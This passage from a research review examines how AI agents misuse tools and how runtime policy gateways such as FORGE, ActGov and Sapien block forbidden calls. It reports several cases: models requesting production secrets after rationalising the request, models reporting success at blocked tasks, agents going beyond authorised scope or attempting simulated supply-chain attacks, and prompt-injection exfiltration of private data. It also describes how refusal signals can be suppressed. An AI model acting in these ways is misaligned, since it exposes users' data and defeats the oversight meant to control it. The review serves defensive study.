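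Those legitimate requests revealed a different problem. DeepSeek made forbidden calls in 92 runs even though nobody had tried to manipulate it, while Claude made none in 648 such runs. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the user asked only for the current value of a logging setting. DeepSeek retrieved it, then issued a second call for the entire configuration.

DeepSeek also reversed the usual effect of the tool-encouraging prompt. Its safe rate rose from 21% to 50% because it made about half as many tool calls when told to make more. Cartagena and Teixeira offer no firm explanation. The same prompt change can affect models in opposite ways, so a company that changes its prompt needs to test the new wording on the model it uses.

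### What enforcement changed

In a third of the runs, software outside the model blocked forbidden calls under rules called enforcement contracts (explained in the next section) and removed personal data from tool results. Cartagena and Teixeira counted a run as a leak when the model attempted a forbidden call and its reply contained planted personal data. Under the neutral prompt, enforcement reduced the leak rate in all six models, by 6 percentage points for Claude and by up to 31 for GLM.

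Enforcement did not detectably change the number of attempts. The largest difference between runs with and without it was 4.5 points, and the samples were large enough to reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points. Cartagena and Teixeira describe enforcement as catching bad calls without changing the model's behaviour.

The design made that result hard to avoid. The code scored each attempt before the software blocked it, and one attempt was enough for a run to count as unsafe. Nothing told the model that enforcement was active until a call failed, so enforcement couldn't deter it before then. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the prompt stated the rules or the agent remembered earlier denials. Cartagena and Teixeira leave behaviour after a denial to later work. In their preliminary observations, some models stop, others retry with different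 tools, and a few report success at a task that the software blocked.

Enforcement also failed to stop many leaks. The paper's combined rates imply that roughly a third of GLM's misuse runs still counted as leaks with blocking on. A blocked call returns no data, so the personal details in those replies presumably came from another source, such as a permitted call or the user's own message.

The enforcement library, Edictum, comes from Cartagena, and the same contracts both define which calls are forbidden and block them. The tests show that the code applies those definitions correctly, but not that a hospital or a bank would have chosen the same ones. The code and data are public, though, and the experiment cost about $120 in model fees, so an independent group could repeat it.

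In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that a request was an attempt to manipulate it and that it would not help bypass security. It then argued that the tools had their own access controls, which could check whether the user had permission, and requested four production passwords and keys. Enforcement was on and blocked the calls. If a company writes loose gateway rules because it trusts the model's judgment, a model that relies on those rules in this way will get the secrets.

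### The same request with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, published in October 2026, Gupta, Saha and colleagues compared separate runs to examine whether a model that refuses a request in chat also refuses it when it has tools. The earlier study measured something different, since it took both of its scores from a single run, although Gupta, Saha and colleagues describe it as posing each request twice.

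Their 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appears in three versions, as plain chat, with tools, and with tools and a user who applies pressure. Half of the requests are harmful and half harmless. Code checks each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as setting an option to include protected health information or filling an approval field with "skip_approval". The main measure takes the harmful requests that a model refused in chat and counts the matching tool runs that contained a forbidden call.

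| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, forbidden call once tools were present | The same under a safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen made forbidden calls more than twice as often. Anyone choosing between them based on chat refusals would have learned very little about how they behave with tools. Pressure from the user raised the rate of forbidden calls for Qwen and Mistral but hardly changed it for the other models. Command R7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. It also called tools on just 40% of harmless requests, so a company might judge it safe partly because it often doesn't use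 tools.

This study did not run the calls. In one transcript, Llama requested sensitive client data but gave the text "client_id" as the client's identifier, so a real database would probably have returned an error. In another, Gemma wrote that it was only simulating a search of privileged legal files and would not carry it out, but its output contained a complete call for a privileged file, which a harness would have run.

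The difference between the prompts is a bigger problem. The chat versions never mention tools, while the tool versions name them and ask the model to use them. Even without tools, a model may refuse a request in one wording and comply with it in another. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from AgentHarm, left the text of each one unchanged, and varied only the instructions and tools around it. Across eight open-weight models, telling the models to behave like agents made little difference to refusals on its own. When the models could see the relevant tools, refusals fell in all eight, even though the instructions asked for an answer in plain English.

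Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in chat. With the tools visible, it refused 55% under one set of instructions, 40% under another, and 10% when ordered to make the call. Gemma-4-12B had the smallest overall drop, from 94% to 78%. Differences in the wording of the request itself can't explain these drops, but the closing instructions varied between settings, and a language model judged the chat replies while code looked for calls in the tool runs.

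### A refusal signal inside the model

The models in these last two studies are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and inspect their internal calculations. As a model processes a prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers, which each of its layers updates. Researchers record the list just before the model produces its first word. They average the lists for harmful requests (μ_harm), average the lists for harmless ones (μ_benign), subtract, and scale the result to length 1:

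r = (μ_harm − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harm − μ_benign‖

This *refusal direction* gives any new prompt a score, x · r, where *x* is the prompt's list of numbers. A higher score means the model's state looks more like its usual state for harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing the direction from a chat model suppresses refusals and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) uses the score to find which parts of an agent's context weaken its safety.

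Gupta and colleagues found that the score fell in four of their five models when tools were present, with Llama the exception. In all five, a randomly chosen run with a forbidden call scored lower than a randomly chosen run without one 76% to 86% of the time.

To test whether the low score causes the forbidden calls, the researchers reset it in the tool runs to its value for the matching chat prompt and changed nothing else. If the lost signal explained the whole problem, the forbidden calls should have disappeared. The reset removed 24% of them in Qwen, 20% in Mistral and 13% in Llama, mostly because the model made no call and rarely because it made a safer one. In Gemma it removed 90%, almost all because the model made no call. Of the calls the altered models still made, 80% to 96% were forbidden.

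Pushing the score higher removed more forbidden calls but also more useful ones. In Mistral, a push strong enough to eliminate almost all forbidden calls cut tool use on harmless requests from 51% to 5%. A gentler push lowered the rate of forbidden calls from 27% to 17% without reducing tool use on harmless requests. The refusal direction therefore seems to influence whether the model acts more than which action it picks. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) helps explain this by identifying an internal signal for the decision to call any tool. The text around an agent's task creates a standing tendency to call tools, and the content of a request can suppress it.

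In some of these models, the direction may not represent refusal. When Gupta and colleagues removed it from Qwen and Gemma, those models refused more harmful chat requests, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Only Command R7B's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves ordinary text largely unchanged, so Gemma's 90% may reflect general damage to its tool use.

Rodríguez and colleagues could still read a request's harmfulness from the models' internal state, both in chat and with tools, but with tools that signal had to be considerably stronger before the model refused. Refusals with tools were also easier to break. The researchers took requests that a model refused in both settings and had a program search for extra characters that would make it comply. Within 40 steps, the program broke 92% of Qwen3-32B's refusals with tools and 8% of its refusals in chat.

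### Whether training can change the calls

If models recognise harm but are less likely to act on that recognition when they have tools, more training might close the gap. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) examined this gap in seven open-weight models of modest size. Each model received 296 harmful requests with a web address, and had one tool, which fetched the page. In 33.6% of the resulting tool calls, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. It had not yet seen the page, so the refusal could not have been a response to the page's contents.

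They then trained each model on 80 harmful requests answered with plain refusals and 80 ordinary requests answered normally. Although the training examples contained no tool calls, harmful calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. These three models still fetched the page for at least 95% of harmless requests.

The other four models gave no clean result. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and Llama-3.2-3B became less likely to do harmless work. Nawal and colleagues used one training recipe and trained each model once, so they treat the experiment as a pilot. The experiment does rule out the strongest claim, that safety in text never transfers to tools.

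Their results also show that counting only calls can miss harmful behavior. Before the extra training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for 8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven. But it wrote a harmful answer to 60% of them from its own knowledge. Like the false answer about the recalled heater, these answers involved no call that a gateway could have blocked.

Developers can also train agents directly on actions. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a design for doing this with an agent that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. The training data include recorded action sequences that completed a risky task without violating a safety condition, and 81 recorded refusals. The design also includes a test of whether later training to improve the agent's abilities erases the safe behaviour.

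A change to the harness can also help the model refuse. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text, including proprietary ones, refused less often when they used tools. One suggested cause is that the harmful request gets buried under tool results. Repeating the original request and image before the final answer restored part of the lost safety.

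### What developers report about newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released several models since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They now test actions as well as text and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a model. Even the older models refused harmful requests fairly often. According to figures HackerNoon quotes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 86% of malicious computer tasks without added safeguards, and Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, both refused 88%.

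Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 better than Opus 4.7 at refusing malicious requests but somewhat less resistant to prompt injection, and reports that added safeguards closed the gap in practice. It says Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6, particularly in resisting injection. Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, although Anthropic adds that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt further improved how Opus 5, released in July 2026, handled harmful requests in conversation, which is consistent with the benefit Cartagena and Teixeira measured for tool calls.

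In early 2026 VentureBeat reported that, by Anthropic's account, persistent attackers got past the defences more than half the time. It also described how the security firm PromptArmor attacked Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with files on a user's computer. PromptArmor hid instructions in a file, and Claude sent private data out through Anthropic's web domain. The model didn't stop the transfer, and neither did the sandbox's network limit, which permitted that domain. The attack worked against Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5.

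The largest reported improvement is in staying within scope. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also reports that Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than Sol and takes fewer potentially destructive actions. If the scope result carries over to real work, changes to the model have removed a failure that outside controls would otherwise have to handle.

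One reason for caution is that a developer designed the test in response to a known failure and ran it on its own model. Another is the number of trials, since no failures in 100 trials would still be compatible with a true failure rate of 3%. Outside testers also found something different. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes evaluations from the model's system card in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on the people who maintain widely used software.

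OpenAI itself uses monitoring as well as training. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), it checks Astra's reasoning and actions in production for signs that the agent is operating outside the user's instructions, and the monitoring system can pause or end the activity.

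## Policy gateways and runtime enforcement: how they work and how they score

The enforcement contracts in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment were a simple form of runtime policy. Each contract described a forbidden tool call, and code outside the model blocked any call that matched. Other systems published in 2026 use richer rules, which can depend on who is asking, what the agent has read and what it has already done. In each, a policy engine decides whether to allow the call, and an *enforcement point* then passes it on or stops it.

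### One refund call, step by step

Suppose again that the refund agent proposes to pay a customer $240 for the torn coat. Two papers give enough detail to follow such a call through a check. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a research monitor for agents. In *Agentao* (2026), Jin, Jiao and Tong describe an open-source harness that they and colleagues at China's Ministry of Public Security make available. The details about Agentao here are its makers' own claims, and they say it offers no formal guarantee of safety.

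1. The enforcement point intercepts the call before any tool code runs. FORGE wraps the function that an agent framework uses to start tools. It also wraps two common Python libraries for web requests, so code inside a tool can't use them to contact the payment company unchecked.
2. The policy engine identifies the caller. The agent's software supplies a certificate, a login token or an API key, and FORGE's engine verifies it. An agent that merely claims to act for a manager gains nothing.
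3. The engine collects the tool's name, the amount, the order number, the caller's role, and the earlier messages and tool results that may have influenced the call. FORGE waits until its record of those events is complete. Otherwise it could miss a document that the agent read a moment earlier.
4. The engine evaluates the rules. Under the $100 rule, it finds that this refund needs a person's approval and that nobody has given it.
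5. The enforcement point acts on the decision. It can release the call, block it, hold it for a person, or change it before releasing it. Here it holds the refund and asks a clerk.
6. The agent receives the tool's result, or an explanation of why the call did not run.
7. The system writes a log entry. Agentao's design requires a record of the decision on every attempted call, plus records of the start and end of each call that runs. Each record carries a session, a turn and a time, so a refund that the clerk refuses still leaves a trace.

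FORGE and Agentao resolve conflicts between rules differently. In FORGE, a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it, and the operator chooses what happens when no rule applies. Agentao goes through its rules in a fixed order and stops at the first match. It starts with built-in safety checks, then applies the session's mode. In read-only mode, any tool that could change something fails at this point. Agentao then checks bans for the current run, the host application's own rules, and the rest of the mode's rules, in that order. If nothing has matched, it checks whether the tool itself is marked as needing confirmation.

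Agentao checks host rules before it checks the refund tool's confirmation mark. If the shop adds a host rule that allows refunds, the $240 payment goes through without a clerk seeing it, which can surprise the person who wrote the rule.

### Credentials for one approved action

An enforcement point can usefully add the credential to a request. FORGE can do this on the server for an outgoing web request, after the check. The agent then never needs to hold the payment key, and a script that bypasses the gateway reaches the payment company without it. Palumbo and colleagues mention the feature only briefly and do not test it.

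A permanent key still works for any refund, so anyone who obtains it can pay out any amount. A short-lived credential for a single action limits the damage. Deloitte's signed tokens and He and Yu's broker, both described earlier, use similar designs. For the coat refund, the credential would cover one payment of $240 on one order and expire soon after the clerk's approval, so a larger amount, a different order or a late retry would fail.

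The payment system, or a broker directly in front of it, must check these terms and keep a record of the credentials it has already accepted. Otherwise the agent could reuse a credential before it expires.

### The message after a denial

A model that is told why its call failed may find a permitted way to finish the task. When FORGE blocks an email, its message gives the reason (sensitive data, influenced by untrusted input) and suggests not writing to outside addresses. Sapien, a Google system described below, returns the argument that failed and the source code of the check it failed. This information is also useful to a hijacked agent trying to get around the check.

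Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a multi-agent system that looks for evidence on drug side effects and that some of them had helped to build. The policy required an agent to register for approval before it queried the US drug regulator's database. GPT-4.1 agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it. The system's answer was correct in every trial, with or without FORGE.

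But the denial message told the agent to call the registration tool repeatedly until it succeeded. Palumbo and colleagues required the repeated calls to test whether agents could follow a procedure with several steps, and the agents could. In a real company, an approver who eventually says yes to anyone who keeps asking would add delay but very little control.

### A rule applied to two emails

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language that computer scientists first developed for querying databases. One example stops an agent from leaking data after it has read a document with planted instructions:

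`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The rule blocks action *a* when three conditions hold together. The action sends something to an outside recipient, untrusted input may have influenced it, and it may carry sensitive data. Further rules spread the second and third conditions from one event to the next, for example:

`Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').`

FORGE keeps a graph in which each message, tool call and tool result is a point, and arrows run from each event to the later events it may have influenced. It uses this graph to apply rules such as one that treats an event as tainted if it depends, directly or indirectly, on another tainted event.

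Palumbo and colleagues tested a policy of this kind on an agent with a set of classified files and an email tool. In one task, the agent had to summarise an internal quarterly report and send the summary to a colleague. In the other, it had to summarise a file about an outside company. That file contained a fake system update with instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside auditor, supposedly for a compliance audit that executives had authorised.

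| Condition | Summary of the quarterly report, to a colleague | Merger plans, to the outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Outside recipient | No | Yes |
| Depends on untrusted input | No | Yes, the planted file |
| Depends on sensitive data | Yes, the classified report | Yes, the merger plans |
| Result | Allowed | Blocked |

An agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, with a prompt that told it not to leak data, sent the merger plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it tried to send them six times across five trials, and FORGE blocked every attempt. The quarterly summary was sent in all five trials both with and without FORGE. FORGE raised the average time per task from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds, partly because the agent took extra steps to respond to denials.

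Five trials is a small sample, but a fixed rule, unlike a model, doesn't vary from run to run. The rule can still fail if the facts it receives are wrong. In this experiment, FORGE used a file's location to decide whether it was untrusted. If the attacker had planted the text in a folder marked as trusted, the rule would have let the merger plans out.

The rule can also block too much. FORGE treats everything the model writes as dependent on the whole conversation so far. Once the agent has read one untrusted file and one sensitive file, it cannot email any outsider, even to confirm a meeting. Palumbo and colleagues accept this because a missing arrow in the graph would be worse. The rule would then miss a real influence.

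The graph is also useful for rules about order. In a demonstration with Microsoft's Copilot coding agent, FORGE blocked the agent from publishing code until a security scanner had passed every recent edit. A scan counted only if it came after the edit. In one scenario, the scan found a vulnerability that the agent had just written, and the agent fixed it before trying again.

### Fixed forms and policies written for one task

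*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each call to a form with a fixed set of fields. Ordinary software fills in some of them, such as whether the call sends data outside and whether an approval from an earlier step is still outstanding. A language model fills in the fields that require reading, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The model picks each value from a fixed list and does not decide whether the call may run.

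The rules then apply to the completed form. Some limit the agent to the tools and resources the user's task requires. Some ban certain actions in every task. Others set conditions for doubtful cases, such as a call whose target may not be the one the user meant.

Because every field has a limited number of values, a program called a solver can search all possible forms before anyone deploys the policy. It looks for a case that satisfies this formula:

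∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Here *r* is a completed form and *v* is a decision. *Domain(r)* means that the form is legal, *P(r, v)* means that the rules give decision *v* for it, and *A(r, v)* is a safety requirement. If the solver finds such a case, the rules have a gap and need revision. If it finds none for any requirement, the policy can go to an administrator for review. The proof does not show that the forms are correct, so if the language model records an attacker's address as one that the user supplied, the verified rules will give a decision based on that error.

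FORGE and ActGov both fix their rules before the user makes a request. Fixed rules are awkward for a general assistant, which should be able to send money when the user asks it to refund a friend, but not when the user asks it to summarize the inbox. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a new policy for each request. At first the model sees only the request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious web page cannot influence it.

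The policy is a pattern of permitted calls. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from a supplier called Acme, the agent must first read the invoices and can then pay only Acme, and only an amount that matches what it has read. Sapien tracks how far the agent has got in the pattern and blocks any call that the pattern doesn't allow next. Where several calls could come next, it tracks all the possibilities until a later call rules some out.

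Some users don't specify the task in their request. For example, a user may tell the agent to do whatever is on an online to-do list. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy, which the model fills after the agent fetches the list. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore widen the policy, although the user did ask the agent to follow the list.

Code also can't judge some things, such as whether an email is a fair summary of a document, so a Sapien policy can send another language model a yes-or-no question. An attacker might trick that model into saying yes, but the email could still go only to the permitted recipient, because ordinary code checks the address.

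Earlier systems of this kind include Progent (Shi et al., 2025) and AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025). Progent uses allow and deny rules on tool names and arguments, and can have a language model revise the rules after a tool returns its result. AgentSpec applies fixed constraints to an agent's actions. Palumbo and colleagues, who built a rival system, say that both have expressive rules and enforce them reliably, but that neither can track influence from one event to the next or across several agents.

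Companies already write access rules in general policy languages such as Amazon's Cedar and Rego, which the Open Policy Agent project uses. Palumbo and colleagues say these languages suit decisions that depend on a person's identity and group and on the resource involved. A shop could write its $100 limit in either language, but a rule about what the agent read earlier would need a separate record of the session.

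### Scores on AgentDojo

FORGE, ActGov and Sapien all have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built in 2024. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. In the attacked runs, a tool result contains instructions meant to divert the agent to the attacker's goal.

| Defence | Agent's model | Successful attacks, without → with the defence | Tasks completed when nobody attacks, without → with | Average time per task, without → with |
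|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools, run by Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 3.1% | 83.7% → 73.4% | 5.9 → 6.4 s |
| FORGE, rules on each argument's origin | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 → 7.7 s |
| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% | 5.9 → 10.2 s |
| ActGov | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% | No timings in the results |
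| Progent, run by Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0.8% | 87.8% → 81.6% | No timings in the results |
| Sapien | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 100% → 5–7%, assuming a hijacked agent | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks | 12–62 → 66–144 s |

In the first three rows, the harness also repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. This repetition alone reduced the attack success rate from 25.2% to 14.1% and raised the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

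The strict rules in the third row, which come from an earlier system called FIDES, block any consequential call once the agent has seen untrusted content. An agent can therefore do very little after reading a web page, and two thirds of the ordinary tasks fail. FORGE's policy depends on where each argument came from. If the user named the recipient, the agent may send the email even after reading an untrusted page. This policy nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, and the attack success rate stayed below 1%.

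With FORGE's policy, about two fewer attacks per hundred succeeded than with the much simpler list of allowed tools, which a language model picks from the user's request, but the agent also completed 11 fewer tasks per hundred. Whether that is a good trade depends on the tools. A bank would probably accept it for transfers, where one successful attack can empty an account. It seems like a poor trade for a travel assistant that only looks up opening hours.

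Nearly all the attacks scored as successes against FORGE caused no forbidden effect. In some, the agent attempted the attacker's calls and FORGE blocked them, but the benchmark counted the attempt anyway. In others, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a certain hotel in its final reply, which does not pass through a check on tool calls. The attack success rate was 0.2% when only attacks that achieved their goal were counted.

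With ActGov, no attacks succeeded against any of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Without it, 3% to 7% of attacks succeeded. But ActGov also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 4 to 14 percentage points, so on these figures a company would lose more work than it saved from attack. The figures probably understate the value of enforcement, because the benchmark uses prepared attacks, and a determined attacker who adapts to the model should succeed more often against an undefended agent.

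ActGov also had an advantage over its competitors, because Zhang and colleagues developed its policy on half of the attack cases and used the other half for the test. Even so, Progent completed more tasks than ActGov with DeepSeek, though a few attacks succeeded against it. ActGov completed more with the other three models.

The gap was much wider on AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues in which the agent must legitimately follow some instructions from third parties. With DeepSeek, the agent completed 60.0% of tasks under ActGov, 21.7% under Progent and 76.7% with no defence. Zhang and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves. Under two other defences, the agent completed no tasks with any model, which may be due as much to how well those defences fitted the test as to their designs.

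### Assuming the agent is already hijacked

The 5% to 7% of attacks that got past Sapien cannot be compared with FORGE's 0.9%, because Sapien's test measured something different from the others. An ordinary test plants an attack and counts how often it succeeds, so a model that ignores the attack improves the score of the defence around it. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and knew the policy, and checked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. Under these assumptions, every attack succeeds by definition when there is no policy.

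This seems the better way to judge a control meant to work when the model fails. Under the same assumption, a plain list of allowed tools still blocked 83% to 87% of AgentDojo attacks, because many of them need a tool unrelated to the user's task.

The list did much worse when the attacker could use the same tools as the user. Tiffany and colleagues tested this on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks involving more than 600 tools. It has no attacks of its own, so they wrote 212, such as changing a rejected job candidate to a strong hire in an interview summary. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 64.6% of these attacks and the list blocked 32.4%.

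Most of the attacks that Sapien missed involved the content of something the agent was allowed to write. A rule can require the interview summary to go into the right file, but it can't easily verify that the summary is true. Tiffany and colleagues counted every check by a second language model as a failure in this test, reasoning that an attacker could mislead it, so Sapien may stop more attacks in practice. In about a sixth of the misses, the model wrote a loose rule when Sapien's language could have expressed a tighter one, for instance by naming a folder instead of a file.

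### When a block helps finish the job

Enforcement raises the number of completed tasks for some kinds of work. In τ²-Bench (Barres et al., 2025), agents handle customer requests under long written rules, and a language model plays the customer. Palumbo and colleagues translated its rules for an airline and an online shop into Datalog and ran 164 tasks four times each with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The agents saw the written rules whether or not FORGE was enforcing them.

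With FORGE, success on the airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 gained the most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Success on the shop tasks barely changed, from 86.3% to 87.4%.

The airline gain came from the 33 combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one call. Success on those rose from 38.6% without FORGE to 69.7% with it. On the other 117, success was 84.8% with or without FORGE. The blocked calls were often mistakes, such as adding checked bags the customer had not requested, cancelling a booking that did not qualify, or refunding money to the wrong account. The agent could usually correct itself after a denial.

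The results on AgentDojo were different because the policy often blocked calls that the job needed. A denial is useful when an agent has made a mistake, but in these cases the agent had nothing to correct. With FORGE's own policy, about 31% of the runs without an attack contained at least one refusal, and the agent completed only 36 of those 151 runs.

Task scores can also hide violations. τ²-Bench mostly checks the final state of the database, so an agent can do things in the wrong order and still pass. Palumbo and colleagues reviewed the shop runs made without FORGE and found 17 in which the agent looked up products before the customer had logged in. Thirteen of them received full marks. This lapse is minor, but a company that measured its agent only by completed tasks would miss serious ones too.

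The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before a booking or a change, but it accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, even one for a different reservation. Kyvvu's path policy, discussed earlier, had the same problem. For the online shop, Palumbo and colleagues tied a carried-over confirmation to the specific order.

### Who writes the rules, and how they go wrong

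FORGE's AgentDojo policy shows how much thought a hand-written rule can take. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy finds the largest file in the listing and allows the agent to delete only that one. But after the deletion, the agent can read the listing again, and the next file is now the largest. An attacker could also produce a search result that contains only one file, which would then be the largest.

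Palumbo and colleagues closed both loopholes with a second rule, which blocks the deletion if any listing the agent has seen points to a different file. But that rule could block a correct deletion because of an outdated listing. They also found a gap they had not closed. In three runs, an attacker got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for dates that matched the user's request. The user had set a price limit, but the policy had no rule about prices.

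A language model can save labour by translating a company's written rules into code. Palumbo and colleagues tried this with the airline's rules. They had the model number each requirement, write a rule for it, and describe the finished rule in plain English without seeing the original, so that they could compare the description with the original. They then checked each policy on recorded conversations and revised it until it agreed with a language model's reading of the written rules.

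Even after these checks, translations of the same document behaved differently. Two of the five translations in the main test matched the hand-written policy on all 15 trials. The worst completed 10, and in one task it blocked a legitimate cancellation every time. The airline's rules allow cancellation on several grounds, including travel insurance with a covered reason, such as illness. The faulty translations required a covered reason for every cancellation.

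The checks missed the error because the agent tried to cancel only three times in the recorded conversations, and all three attempts broke the rules. A policy that banned every cancellation would have matched those examples perfectly. A company that tests a new policy only on known attacks and past mistakes will likewise miss any legitimate actions the policy blocks until customers report them.

ActGov's policies had a similar problem on a larger scale. A language model drafts them from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and failed defences, and people review the result. A policy that blocks almost every action will always score well on attacks, so the share of completed tasks matters too. When Zhang and colleagues moved a policy developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the share of completed tasks fell to 10%, from 60% with a policy developed for AgentDyn. When they moved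 a policy from AgentDyn to AgentDojo, the share fell from 75.5% to 22.4%.

The number of tasks the agent completed also depended on which model drafted the policies. In a smaller test without human review, the agent completed 53% of AgentDyn tasks under policies drafted by DeepSeek-v4-pro, but only about 30% under policies drafted by the other two models. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time with all three models' policies, so measuring security alone would not have revealed this difference.

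Sapien writes a new policy each time, so it avoids the problem of moving a policy to unfamiliar work. Its mistakes come from writing the policy before it reads the data. One policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", the name the user had given, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Other policies left out a lookup tool that the agent needed.

A mistaken block did less harm when the agent had another way to do the task. On the long Toolathlon tasks, Sapien blocked about two calls per task, and the agent got past 84% of the blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked only 54 calls in 388 runs, but just 17 of those blocks were followed by a call that it allowed. These blocks mostly stopped the task's central step, such as sending the email or changing the payment.

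A crude policy can cause more wrongful blocks than a detailed one. The model that wrote the lists of allowed tools had to permit email completely or not at all. In one AgentDojo task, it blocked email because email might leak data, so the agent couldn't send a reply that the user's to-do list called for. Sapien allowed the reply, but only to the person who had sent the list.

### Where the time goes

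Checking a call against fixed rules takes almost no time. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's policy engine took a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision, or 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Sapien's coded checks also took less than a millisecond.

Language models account for most of the delay. Sapien took an average of 43 to 100 seconds, depending on the model, to write a policy for each AgentDojo task, although most of those tasks need only three or four steps. On Toolathlon it took 148 seconds, but the tasks were long and the policy helped the agent avoid some unnecessary steps. The average task time on Toolathlon rose by about a quarter, from 548 to 679 seconds. Checks by a second language model added a few more seconds per task on AgentDojo.

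Denials also slow the agent down, because it has to work out another step. On AgentDojo, FORGE's own policy raised the median running time by about 6% but the average by 30%, which suggests that most runs were hardly affected and a minority became much slower. On the τ²-Bench tasks, where agents tended to recover quickly, average time rose by less than 7%.

A refund agent does the same kind of work all day, so the shop can spend weeks on one policy and then check each call against it in under a millisecond. The shop would have little reason to generate a new policy for every complaint. A personal assistant gets a different request each time, so its user has to either wait a minute or more while the system generates a policy before the assistant starts, or accept broader permissions.

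## Tests of whether enforcement covers every action

A policy engine can check only the calls that reach it. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) notes that FORGE's checks, for example, miss shell commands and network connections that a program opens directly. The company therefore has to ensure for itself that every action passes through the engine (complete mediation).

For the refund agent, these routes commonly lie outside the gateway:

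- Code that the agent runs, such as the script that pays a refund without the refund tool.
- Other processes on the same machine. A background program can keep working after the agent's task has ended, and local programs can pass data to each other without using the network.
- Shared files. Suppose the accounting system pays every refund listed in a certain folder each night. An agent that can write to the folder can then cause a payment without calling the refund tool.
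- Credentials that work from anywhere. The payment company may accept the shop's key from any program that has it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found that three coding agents did nothing to stop one process from reading the keys in another process's settings when both ran under the same user account.

### Approval and stop functions in six frameworks

Companies often build agents on a framework, a software kit that supplies the harness. Frameworks include functions that pause for approval, cancel a run or end it after a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) tested whether these functions stop an agent's actions from taking effect in LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan is an independent researcher, and the paper also tests Khan's own fix.

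The test was whether the frameworks met four conditions, which their documentation implies but does not formally promise:

1. Nothing that needs approval takes effect between the pause and the person's decision.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. Resuming a run does not repeat an effect.
4. Nothing further takes effect after the software reports that the run has stopped.

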